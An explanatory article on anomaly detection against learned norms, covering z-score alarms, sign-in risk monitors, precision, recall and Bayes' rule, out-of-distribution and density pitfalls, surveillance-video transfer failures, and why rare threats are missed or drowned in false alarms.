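# Anomaly detection against learned norms, and why rare but critical events are dismissed as noise

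## How a monitor learns what is normal

Anomaly detection is the search for patterns in data that depart from expected behaviour. Banks use it to detect card fraud, doctors to find abnormalities in heart recordings, and network operators to detect intruders. In most of these uses, a program builds a description of normal behaviour from past data instead of using one written beforehand. It raises an alarm when a new observation differs too much from that description.

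Many of the results are unwanted. *Anomaly Detection*, a standard survey of the field (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), distinguishes anomalies from noise by whether they interest the analyst, and describes noise as a hindrance. Two readings with identical values can therefore be an anomaly in one case and noise in the other, and a program that has only the numbers cannot tell which is which. This is the underlying problem with rare and dangerous events, which can look just like a faulty sensor or a typing error in the data.

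### From past logins to an alarm

A thief with a stolen password passes the password check, so online services need another way to detect him. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, 2022) describes one method, risk-based authentication, in which the service records features of each login and asks for further proof of identity when they differ widely from those of earlier logins.

Microsoft sells a monitor of this kind, called "unfamiliar sign-in properties", as part of its Entra ID Protection service. It stores each user's past sign-ins and compares every new one with them by IP address, location, device, browser and a few other properties. For a new user, the detection stays off for at least five days, until the algorithm has enough sign-ins for comparison, and it can switch off again after the user has been inactive for a long time. Once on, it rates an unfamiliar sign-in as low, medium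 or high risk, depending on how familiar the properties are.

A monitor's *norm* is the description of normal behaviour it has learned from past data. The *anomaly score* measures how far a new observation departs from the norm, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a *threshold*.

A simpler monitor makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a small firm counts the failed login attempts on its server each day, and for ten days the counts are 6, 3, 7, 9, 5, 6, 3, 7, 5 and 9. They add up to 60, so the mean is 6. The squared differences from the mean add up to 40, which is 4 per day on average, and the square root of 4 gives a standard deviation of 2. Those two numbers, 6 and 2, are the entire norm. On the eleventh day the server records 14 failures:

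score = (observation − mean) / standard deviation = (14 − 6) / 2 = 4

With a threshold of 3, the monitor raises an alarm.

A score of 4 is a distance from the mean in standard deviations, not a probability. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, guarantees only that at most 1 observation in 16 lies four or more standard deviations from the mean. If the counts follow a bell curve, the figure is about 1 in 16,000. Ten days of data are too few to show which figure is closer to the true rate.

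The score also doesn't show what caused the failures. Fourteen failures on the Monday after a holiday, when half the staff have forgotten their passwords, also score 4. An attacker who tries only three passwords a day raises the total on an average day to 9 failures, which scores 1.5. Even on a day as bad as the worst in the record, he raises it only to 12, which is at the threshold but not above it, so the monitor does not report him.

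Engineers often set the threshold from the scores of normal data. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) describes a log monitor with its threshold at the 99.9th percentile, so about one normal entry in a thousand should exceed it. On a normal dataset of 2,041 entries, that would mean about two false alarms. The monitor raised 12, or 0.59%, which is still low but about six times the expected rate. The expected rate holds only for data that resemble the data used to set the threshold.

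### Other ways to score, and what they assume

The mean and standard deviation work for a single measurement with one typical value. Most monitors handle many features at once, and their designers can choose from four main families of score.

- Density methods estimate how thickly past observations lie around the new one. A sparse neighbourhood means a high score.
- Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to the closest past observations. The log monitor with the 99.9th-percentile threshold takes the mean distance to the nearest five.
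- Reconstruction methods train a model to reproduce normal data and use the error of the copy as the score. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe camera systems that rebuild the road surface in this way, so that an obstacle shows up as a patch the model rebuilt badly.
- Isolation methods, the subject of the survey *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024), cut the data at random places until each observation stands alone. An observation that takes few cuts to separate gets a high score.

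No family of detectors is best for all data. *MSAD* (2025), a study of how to choose among detectors for time series, reports that the most accurate model differs from one series to another even when the anomalies are of the same type.

All four need past data that are mostly normal. Designers often train monitors on normal examples alone because, as Chandola and colleagues explain, representative anomalies can be hard to collect. In spacecraft fault detection, an anomaly would mean an accident, and nobody has a representative collection of those. Other monitors train on unlabelled records, on the assumption that these contain very few anomalies. If that assumption fails, the monitor can miss anomalies. In the example of the firm's server, adding one day on which an unnoticed attack caused 50 failures to the ten ordinary days would raise the mean to 10 and the standard deviation to 12.8.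 A day with 14 failures would then score 0.3 instead of 4, and an exact repeat of the attack would score 3.1, barely over the threshold.

### Learned profiles and lists of known threats

An older and more direct way to find an intruder is to look for things that intruders are known to do. The same Microsoft service does this too. One detection flags sign-ins from IP addresses that Microsoft's analysts associate with state-backed or criminal groups. Another compares passwords found in data breaches with the organisation's current ones, and rates any match as high risk because the password is known to have been exposed. Neither depends on how the user normally behaves, but they can only catch threats that somebody has already listed.

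Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* started from the premise that someone who exploits a weakness in a computer system will use the system abnormally. A monitor could therefore keep a statistical profile of each user, compare every new log entry with the profile, update the profile as behaviour changed, and report departures. Since the profile describes the user rather than attacks, the monitor might catch an intruder who used an undescribed method to exploit an undiscovered flaw. A list of known attacks cannot do this, which remains the best argument for learned norms.

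But the premise fails when an attack resembles ordinary work, and Chandola and colleagues note that attackers adapt to make their actions appear normal. And plenty of abnormal use is innocent, such as when people travel, buy new phones or change jobs. A profile that updates itself can also learn to treat the wrong behaviour as normal.

### Single points, contexts and sequences

Whether an event is an anomaly at all depends on what the norm describes. Chandola and colleagues distinguish three cases.

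A *point anomaly* is a single observation that stands out from the rest, such as a card payment far larger than any the customer has made before. The fourteen failed logins are another example.

A *contextual anomaly* is an observation that is unusual only because of the circumstances in which it occurs. For example, suppose a shopper spends $100 a week, except in Christmas week, when the bill reaches $1,000. A weekly bill of $1,000 in July is then anomalous, even though the shopper has spent that much before. A monitor that scores the amount without considering the date cannot detect it.

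A *collective anomaly* is a group of observations that are unremarkable individually but unusual together. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of a bank customer who occasionally withdraws $500 but then does so every day for a week. In computer security, Chandola and colleagues describe a log that records a buffer overflow (more data sent to a program than its memory can hold), then a remote login, then a file transfer. Each event also appears elsewhere in the log without being anomalous, but this sequence is typical of a break-in followed by data theft.

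The patient attacker who tries three passwords a day is also a collective anomaly, and whether the monitor detects him depends on the period over which it counts failed logins. Over 25 days the firm expects 150 failures, with a standard deviation of 10 if the days are independent. The attacker adds 75, which raises the 25-day total to 7.5 standard deviations above normal, while the daily counts average only 1.5 above.

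According to the 2020 survey, some methods built for point anomalies miss the other two kinds entirely. This matters because, as Chandola and colleagues observe, most research on algorithms has dealt with simple anomalies, while the interesting ones in most applications are complex.

### Counting the errors

Testing a monitor requires cases already known to be normal or anomalous. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) built a small test network, generated ordinary logins and simulated attacks on it, and condensed the logs into 75 scenarios. They labelled 51 anomalous, meaning at least suspicious enough to investigate, and 24 normal. They then ran several detectors on the scenarios, including Wazuh, a security platform that matches events against fixed rules; OpenSearch Anomaly Detection, which learns a norm from numerical features of the log and scores departures from it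 with an isolation method; and Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model Meta released in 2024.

| Detector | Threats that raised an alarm | Threats missed | Harmless cases that raised an alarm | Harmless cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wazuh | 16 | 35 | 1 | 23 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 38 | 0 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 6 | 2 | 22 |

Three measures follow from the counts. *Recall* is the share of true threats that raise an alarm, which for Wazuh is 16 of 51, or 31%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless observations that raise an alarm, here 1 of 24, or 4%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are true threats, here 16 of 17, or 94%. The denominators differ, and confusing them causes many mistakes. For example, Wazuh's false positive rate is 4%, but 6% of its alarms (1 of 17) are false.

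OpenSearch is the only one of the three detectors with a learned norm. Everything it flagged in this test was suspicious (perfect precision), but it passed three quarters of the suspicious scenarios as ordinary (25% recall). Subtle cases account for only part of this, since it caught 3 of the 20 scenarios that Henshaw and Karmakar rated as borderline and just 10 of the 31 more blatant ones.

The test is small, though, and the comparison with the language model is uneven. Zero false alarms in 24 harmless cases is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 12%. Llama received a written summary of each scenario that grouped related events, plus a list of seven warning signs to look for, whereas OpenSearch worked from numerical features. Some of Llama's lead probably comes from the work that went into writing the summaries.

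A fourth measure, the *AUC*, uses the scores themselves. It is the probability that a random threat scores higher than a random harmless observation, with ties counted as half. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.) Suppose two threats score 4 and 1.5, and three harmless days score 0.5, 1 and 2. The threat scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a threat and a harmless day, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, it measures how well the scores rank threats above harmless observations, but not how many alarms someone will have to read.

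### Bayes' rule

Recall and the false positive rate measure how likely an alarm is when a threat is present and when it is absent, respectively. A person who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is that the threat is real. Bayes' rule calculates this from recall, the false positive rate and the *base rate*, which is the share of all observations that are true threats.

In words, the probability that an alarm is true equals the share of all observations that are threats with an alarm, divided by the share of all observations that have an alarm for any reason. With T for a threat, H for a harmless observation and A for an alarm:

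P(T | A) = P(A | T) × P(T) / [P(A | T) × P(T) + P(A | H) × P(H)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(T | A) is the precision, P(A | T) is the recall, P(A | H) is the false positive rate, and P(T) is the base rate. P(H) is 1 − P(T).

The Wazuh counts can serve as a check. The base rate is 51/75, or 0.68. Recall times base rate is 0.314 × 0.68 = 0.213, and the false positive rate times the harmless share is 0.042 × 0.32 = 0.013. Dividing 0.213 by the sum of the two gives 0.94, the same precision as before. Henshaw and Karmakar chose that base rate to study missed detections. Attacks make up a far smaller share of logins on a live network, so the same detector would have a much lower precision there.

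### Between the event and the response

A monitor can miss a threat before anyone reads an alarm. One of Microsoft's detections is still switched off on the third day of a new account, so it will miss a thief who signs in then. Another, "atypical travel", looks for sign-ins from two places too far apart for the time between them. To spare analysts obvious false alarms, it ignores VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else, and locations that the user's colleagues regularly use. This is sensible, but a thief who uses one of those routes may escape detection. If an alarm does go off, it joins a queue with all the others, and a tired analyst can still close it. Assessing any such system therefore means asking where a true threat can be lost between the event and the response.

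## Rare, unfamiliar and dangerous events are not the same

An anomaly score measures distance from the norm, but people usually install monitors to detect things like burglars, failing engines or tumours, which they hope will score high. Whether they do depends on three separate properties of an event: how rare it is, whether its source is familiar, and whether it can do harm.

### Three properties of an event

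An event is *rare* if it belongs to a class of outcomes with low probability under the norm. The definition refers to a class, such as "more than 13 failed logins in a day", because any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, even an ordinary temperature like 20.317 degrees.

An event is *out-of-distribution* if it came from a different process than the training data did. The recorded values may not reveal this. A thief who signs in on the victim's own laptop at nine in the morning leaves the same record as the victim would. Conversely, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution rather than from a different process. For example, an honest user will produce a few strange logins over ten years.

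A *hazard* is an event that can cause serious harm, however common or rare it is. Its expected loss is a separate quantity, the harm multiplied by the probability. Past data can help to estimate how rare or unfamiliar an event is, but whether it is dangerous depends on its consequences, and a log of harmless logins contains no information about the harm a break-in would cause.

| Rare under the norm | Out-of-distribution | Hazardous | Example |
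|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | A pedestrian steps in front of a car in a busy city |
| Yes | No | No | Half the staff forget their passwords over a holiday |
| Yes | No | Yes | A pump fails in a way that its operators see once in ten years |
| No | Yes | Yes | A thief uses a stolen password on the victim's laptop in office hours |
| Yes | Yes | No | A photograph of a house number reaches a program that learned from pictures of animals |
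| Yes | Yes | Yes | A thief uses the same password at 3 a.m. from another continent |

Monitors with learned norms work best on the events in the last row. The events in the harmless rows cause false alarms. No score computed from the login record can detect the thief on the victim's laptop, because his record is identical to the victim's.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference between rare and foreign inputs with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, while a rare European sign is within them but may not be learned by the model because few training images show it. The review uses "out-of-distribution" for both, although the stricter definition covers only the Chinese sign. The remedies differ because more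 photographs of European roads will help with the rare sign but not with the Chinese one, where the car has to detect that it has left its domain.

The same review lists a fault in which a temperature module assumes Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 would then look like a warm summer day, well within the norm, when the air is just below freezing and there may be ice on the road. The number is ordinary even though the process has changed and the result is dangerous.

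### The densest point is not a typical one

Density methods treat an event as unfamiliar if its density is low. Density is probability per unit of volume, so the probability that an event falls in a region depends on the region's volume as well as its density. This rarely causes trouble with one or two measurements per event. With a thousand, the region of highest density can have so little volume that events almost never fall there, so an event can be unfamiliar even though its density is high.

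Suppose a plant has 1,000 independent sensors, each rescaled so that its normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density of a combined reading at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at r = 0, where every sensor shows exactly its mean.

Yet the plant will practically never produce such a reading. The squared distance r² is the sum of 1,000 squared sensor values that each average 1, so it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45. A typical reading is therefore about 31.6 (√1,000) standard deviations from the centre, and nearly all readings are between 29 and 34.

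A thin shell at distance r from the centre has a volume proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, so the probability of landing in it is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹ × exp(−r²/2), which peaks at √999, again about 31.6. The probability density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰ (a number with 218 digits) times the density at a typical reading, but the region around the centre has so little volume that readings almost never fall there.

Software often fills in a missing value with the average of past values. If all 1,000 sensors in a plant failed at once and the software replaced each reading with its mean, the result would be the densest point in the space. A density score would then rate the plant as more normal with no working sensors than in any state it had ever been in.

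Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar failure in real image models. They trained Glow, a model that computes the exact density of any image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which fall as likelihood (the density the model assigns to an image) rises. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389, so on average the model assigned far higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of picture it was trained on. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

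The same result appeared with other datasets. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to their own kind of image. Two other types of model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap for a simplified version of Glow by the means and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's density.

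Much the same team offered a remedy a year later. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, observed that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything resembling a house number, despite the high likelihood. They proposed asking whether an input has the *usual* density instead of a high one. If H is the average of −log p(x) over normal data, known as the entropy, then an input is typical when

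|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. The test rejects inputs with too much density as well as those with too little. In the plant, the left-hand side works out as half the difference between r² and 1,000. An ordinary reading gives a value of around 20, and the centre gives 500, so the test catches the dead sensors easily.

On images, the test averages −log p(x) over a batch and takes its tolerance from held-out normal data. It caught the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss a foreign process whose typical inputs all fall inside the model's own typical set. In an extreme example from the plant, one sensor reads 31.6 and the other 999 read exactly 0, so r² is about 1,000 and the test classifies the reading as typical. A less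 contrived case is a single sensor at 8 standard deviations while the rest behave normally. This adds about 63 to r², only 1.4 times its usual variation, so neither the typicality test nor a density threshold is likely to detect it. A separate monitor on that sensor would have raised an alarm at once.

### Density depends on the units

Some researchers had blamed the house-number result on poor density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect estimate would not solve the problem. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, whether an event is classed as anomalous shouldn't depend on how it is described. For example, an image is still the same image in a different file format. If an invertible function f converts one description into another, no information is lost, so an event that was anomalous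 before the conversion should be anomalous after it.

Densities break this principle. For a single variable, the change-of-variables formula is

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

so density falls where f stretches the scale and rises where f compresses it. The time between logins makes a simple example. Suppose that the gaps on a server follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. One engineer records the gap in hours, and another records its natural logarithm.

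| Gap between logins | Density, in hours | Density, in log hours |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 1 hour | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 5 hours | 0.007 | 0.034 |

The 36-second gap is the most normal of the three on the first engineer's scale and the most anomalous on the second's. A program guessing passwords would produce very short gaps, so the choice of scale could decide whether a monitor notices such a program. The probabilities are the same on both scales, with about 1% of gaps lasting 36 seconds or less and about 0.7% lasting five hours or more.

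Le Lan and Dinh show that the problem is general. Under weak assumptions, a change of coordinates can spread any distribution evenly over a cube. Every point then has a density of 1, so neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can distinguish them. Other changes of coordinates can produce any desired ranking of the points by density.

Rarity alone doesn't determine which readings are anomalies either, because there are infinitely many ways to pick out 5% of a distribution. On a bell curve, readings more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean make up 5% of the total, and so do readings within 0.063 standard deviations of it. People call the first group outliers because they believe faults push readings outwards.

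An engineer could fairly reply that nobody works with unlimited data and arbitrary coordinates, and that choosing good features is how knowledge of the subject gets into a monitor. Le Lan and Dinh would largely agree, but they object that designers rarely justify the choice, and they ask for the assumptions to be explicit. Their argument is therefore less damaging to density methods than the title suggests. These methods can work, but their success is partly due to whoever decided what to measure and on what scale.

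### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

By 2025 the criticism had spread from density models to the more popular approach of reusing an image classifier. A classifier converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a confidence score for each label. Some detectors raise an alarm when the features lie far from those of the training images, and others when no label has a high score.

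Li and colleagues argue that neither a classifier's features nor its uncertainty measures whether an input falls outside the categories it was trained on. A classifier learns only the differences that separate its own categories. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because it had never needed to tell cats from dogs, their features overlapped so much that a distance-based detector reached an AUC of 0.537, barely above chance. Uncertainty is also unreliable, because an ambiguous picture of a familiar category can leave the classifier unsure, while a completely foreign object may receive a confident label if it shares one decisive feature with trucks.

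Li and colleagues tested how much a better distance measure could achieve by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, an advantage no real detector has. On the harder datasets it still couldn't separate the two groups cleanly, so any method that uses those features can't avoid some of the errors. Irrelevant features caused some of the remaining errors. Discarding them raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the features worth keeping for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer who doesn't know what the foreign inputs will look like can't choose which features to keep. Larger models, ensembles and training on sample outliers did not remove the underlying mismatch. Li and colleagues also find that newer generative models, including diffusion models, have their own limits.

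They accept that the task isn't inherently hopeless, since a dog is plainly different from a truck, and that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Learning theory only partly answers the question of when success can be expected.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only normal examples, approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of normal and foreign data in a given collection. They prove that no algorithm can do so when the collection contains every possible combination.

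Overlap is the main obstacle. Suppose that a day with 14 failed logins can follow either a holiday or an attack. Let α be the share of attack days. A necessary condition for learning is that, for every α,

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal days + α × lowest error on attack days

The right-hand side is zero because the rule "always normal" makes no errors on normal days and the rule "always an attack" makes none on attack days. But if both kinds of day can produce the same count, every rule makes some errors on the mixture, so the left-hand side is above zero and the equation fails. In practice, the best way to classify a count of 14 depends on how common attacks are, and a record of normal days contains no information about that.

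Even when normal and foreign data don't overlap, detection isn't always learnable. Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, it is learnable on such data if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also study the realistic case in which the designer has a limited number of normal datasets. If inputs lie in a bounded range, detection is then learnable if and only if a condition called *compatibility* holds. For each normal dataset, a single rule must come arbitrarily close to the lowest error on the normal data and, at the same time, on every kind of foreign data that might accompany it. This can hold when foreign images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that one algorithm shouldn't be expected to work everywhere.

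Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful result by using a weaker definition of learnability. Under this definition, the number of examples needed may differ from case to case, with no limit fixed in advance.

| What is known about the data | Learnable, with no limit on examples? | Learnable, with a limit fixed in advance? |
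|---|---|---|
| Normal and foreign data do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a known width separates them | Yes | Yes, if normal data span a limited range |
| They do not overlap, and either the normal or the foreign data have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if normal data span a limited range |
| They do not overlap, and normal data fill a region without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
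| The same, and normal data also have a density | Yes | No |

The result in the second row holds because, if every foreign input lies more than a known distance from the normal region, anything within that distance of a past normal observation must be normal. The detector accepts those inputs and rejects the rest, and the accepted area fills the normal region as observations accumulate. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with a justified threshold. The justification fails against an attacker who deliberately closes that distance by imitating ordinary behaviour.

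### Surveillance cameras in a new place

These limits also show up in video surveillance. Rashidi's single-author preprint *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (June 2026) tested whether a norm learned from one surveillance camera works on another. It used four public datasets of pedestrians on walkways and campuses. In each, the training footage is entirely normal, and the test footage contains events such as a cyclist on the walkway or a person running.

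Rashidi used four existing image models (CLIP, DINOv2, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0) to convert each frame into features, without training them further on the footage. A frame's anomaly score was its average dissimilarity to the five most similar normal frames. Combining the four models with four training datasets and four test datasets gave 64 evaluations, 48 of which compared footage from one dataset with a norm from another.

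| | Same dataset | Different dataset | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | 0.704 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| Median false alarms per hour at 90% recall | 26,406 | 32,456 | 32,400 |

At the assumed 10 frames per second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour. A detector that scored frames at random would have to flag 90% of all frames to catch 90% of the anomalous ones. In an hour of harmless footage, that is 32,400 frames, the figure in the last column. A norm applied to a new scene did no better. The median over all 64 evaluations was 31,931 frames.

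Some results were below chance. When CLIP features from one of the walkway datasets served as the norm for the ShanghaiTech campus footage, the AUC was 0.340, so normal frames tended to score higher than anomalous ones. Rashidi attributes this to the norm having captured the background of the first scene, which made ordinary frames of the second look strange. A different scoring rule, tested on three of the datasets, produced almost the same drop. DINOv2 had the best average on familiar scenes (0.725) and the worst on new ones (0.490). Rashidi takes this as a sign that stronger features transfer worse, but the four averages on new scenes range only from 0.490 to 0.511, which is too close to rank them with much confidence.

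The cross-dataset figure is also a severe test. Normal footage is easy to collect, and an operator could train the system on a week of footage from a new camera before switching on the alarms, much as Microsoft's sign-in monitor waits several days with each new user. The same-dataset figures are the relevant ones for that operator, but they are still poor, at 26,406 false alarms an hour, or about 73% of harmless frames. Counting every frame as a separate alarm exaggerates the workload, because a guard would treat ten seconds of one cyclist as a single event, but grouping frames helps much less when nearly three quarters of them are flagged.

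The audit covers only frozen features of whole frames, and Rashidi notes that systems trained end to end on video, or models that track movement over time, might give different numbers. The preprint also has a small inconsistency, since the weakest model on familiar scenes is CLIP according to its text but ResNet-50 according to its table.

The labels in these datasets mark events that were absent from the training footage, such as a bicycle on a footpath, which is seldom a threat. These events are not always rare in the test footage either. In one dataset, 82% of the test frames count as anomalous. Rashidi observes that a system sold as a detector of suspicious behaviour treats the unusual as dangerous. Even a perfect AUC on these datasets would only show that the system could find unusual events.

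### Rare events inside the norm

Unlike the events discussed so far, some events would not be expected to stand out, because each one lies in a well-populated part of the norm. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*. They regard it as the hardest in the field and expect it to become more important as better models account for the obvious anomalies.

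One approach is to look for regions of the norm that contain more events than expected, rather than judge each event individually. Suppose a region usually holds 1% of observations. A batch of 10,000 should then contain about 100 from that region, with a standard deviation of about 10. If it contains 150, the excess is five standard deviations, even though none of the 150 is unusual on its own. But nobody knows in advance which regions to check, and a search of enough regions will turn up an excess somewhere by chance.

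The detector, called SPARKER, compares a batch with a reference sample known to be clean. It places a handful of movable bell-shaped bumps, or kernels, in the space of features and adjusts them to fit the logarithm of the ratio between the batch's density and the reference's. The ratio is 1 wherever batch and reference agree, so the kernels move towards places where the two differ. They start wide, to explore, and gradually narrow. They repel one another so they don't all settle on the same anomaly. Grosso and colleagues keep the number of kernels small because a more flexible model would fit more chance excesses, and a real one would then have to be larger to stand out. To set the alarm level, they run the procedure on 300 clean batches and record how large the differences become by chance.

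In one test, Grosso and colleagues mixed photographs of striped textures into ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the stripes made up 1% of the batch, SPARKER detected the contamination in 46% of trials, at a false positive rate of 5%. Methods designed to find outliers detected it in fewer than 20%. In another test, which they call intrusion detection, they took batches of 1,000 lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* and replaced some with imitations written by a language model. When 5% of the lines were imitations, SPARKER detected the altered batches almost every time, at least five times as often as the alternatives. The imitations were detectable because they were repetitive, with many opening with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a phrase that Dante never used.

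At a 46% detection rate, the method still misses more than half of the contaminated batches, and at a 5% false positive rate, it flags one clean batch in twenty. It also needs a clean reference sample, which a firm with an undiscovered intruder on its network may not have. Its greatest limitation for safety is that it needs repetition. If a region normally holds 100 of 10,000 observations, a hazard that occurs there once raises the count only to 101. To catch it, a monitor needs another measurement on which the event differs from its neighbours.

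## Why most alarms for rare events are false

A good monitor raises an alarm when a rare threat stands out from the norm, but most of its alarms may still be false. Harmless observations outnumber threats so heavily that flagging even a tiny share of them by mistake can produce more false alarms than real ones.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) uses the standard example from medicine. A test gives the right result for 99% of ill people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 100 people are ill and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1% also test positive, which is 9,999. A person with a positive result therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill (99 in 10,098). Most people guess a much higher figure because they think about the test's accuracy and forget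 how rare the disease is, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

### Precision as odds

Bayes' rule becomes simpler when it compares the true alarms with the false ones instead of with all alarms. With b for the base rate, r for the recall and f for the false positive rate:

true alarms / false alarms = [b / (1 − b)] × [r / f]

The odds of a threat after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely an alarm is when a threat is present than when it is absent. In the medical example, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and the test multiplies them by 99, which gives 1 to 101.

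Half of all alarms will be true only if the false positive rate is about as low as the base rate. Better recall helps much less, because raising it from 50% to 100% only doubles the odds that an alarm is true, while false positive rates can differ between detectors by a factor of a thousand. The table gives the precision of a detector with 90% recall.

| Base rate | False positive rate of 1 in 100 | False positive rate of 1 in 1,000 |
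|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 2 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% |

### A million records a day

Axelsson applied this to a small computer site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. He assumed that each day the site writes a million audit records and suffers at most two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. He took the figure of ten from his earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs. The base rate is then 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

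Suppose the detector catches every intrusive record. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it also flags about 1,000 harmless records, so precision is 20 in 1,020, or 2%. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, it flags only 10 harmless records, and precision rises to 20 in 30, or 67%. At a more realistic 70% recall, precision at this lower false positive rate falls to 14 in 24, or 58%. These figures match Axelsson's results, except that he rounds 67% down to 66%. The earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), misprints that number as 0.66%, but describes it as about two thirds in the same sentence.

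He concluded that the false positive rate, rather than recall, limits how useful an intrusion detector can be. The argument has four premises:

1. Intrusions account for about 2 in 100,000 of the observations the detector has to judge.
2. The detector judges each observation separately and answers yes or no.
3. Detectors have great difficulty reaching a false positive rate near 1 in 100,000 while still catching most intrusions.
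4. A security officer loses faith in the alarms once about half of them are false.

The arithmetic is sound, but each premise is open to objection.

### Records, events or incidents

The base rate depends on what counts as one observation. Axelsson uses two units, single records and "events" of ten records each. There are 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. In this case the base rate is 2 in 100,000 with either unit, so the precision doesn't change.

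Precision changes if the detector classifies individual records but the officer investigates incidents. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the 20 true alarms come from only two intrusions, but the 10 false ones may have 10 unrelated causes. The officer would then have 12 possible incidents to investigate, two of them real, and the precision would be 17% instead of 67%.

John McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), calls this the unit of analysis problem. He was criticising a large evaluation, run by Lincoln Laboratory for the US defence research agency DARPA, that scored all detectors by network session. McHugh argues that the right unit is the body of data on which a detector bases each decision. This is the packet for a program that looks for suspicious patterns in single packets (the small pieces in which networks send data), and the session for one that follows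 a whole exchange between two computers. Percentages for the two programs have different denominators and aren't directly comparable.

Judging larger units, such as users instead of events, can make the problem look easier than it is. Suppose Axelsson's site has 24 users and the detector judges each user once a day. If the two intrusions affect different users, the base rate rises to 2 in 24, or 8%. But each user produces about 4,200 events a day. If the detector raises an alarm whenever any one of those events looks suspicious, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per event becomes about 4% per user per day. The site still gets roughly one false alarm a day, and the precision is 69%, almost what it was before.

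Grouping records helps only when the detector uses the extra information in the larger unit. For example, the attempts of the attacker who tries three passwords a day stand out over 25 days but not over one. Axelsson accepts that someone using a stolen identity may leave far more than ten records, and that his scenario fits quick attacks better than slow ones.

Counting false alarms per day avoids the choice of unit, and a manager can use the number to decide how many people to hire. McHugh objects to it as a measure of a detector's quality because it also depends on how much traffic the network carries. The same detector would look twice as bad on a network with twice the traffic.

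### Nobody knows the base rate

Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective and hopes that later work will measure them. Measuring them is difficult because a site can count only the intrusions it notices. Counting alarms doesn't help much either. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the site expects 100 false alarms a day from its 100,000 events. That number would vary by about 10 by chance, which is enough to hide a difference of two intrusions.

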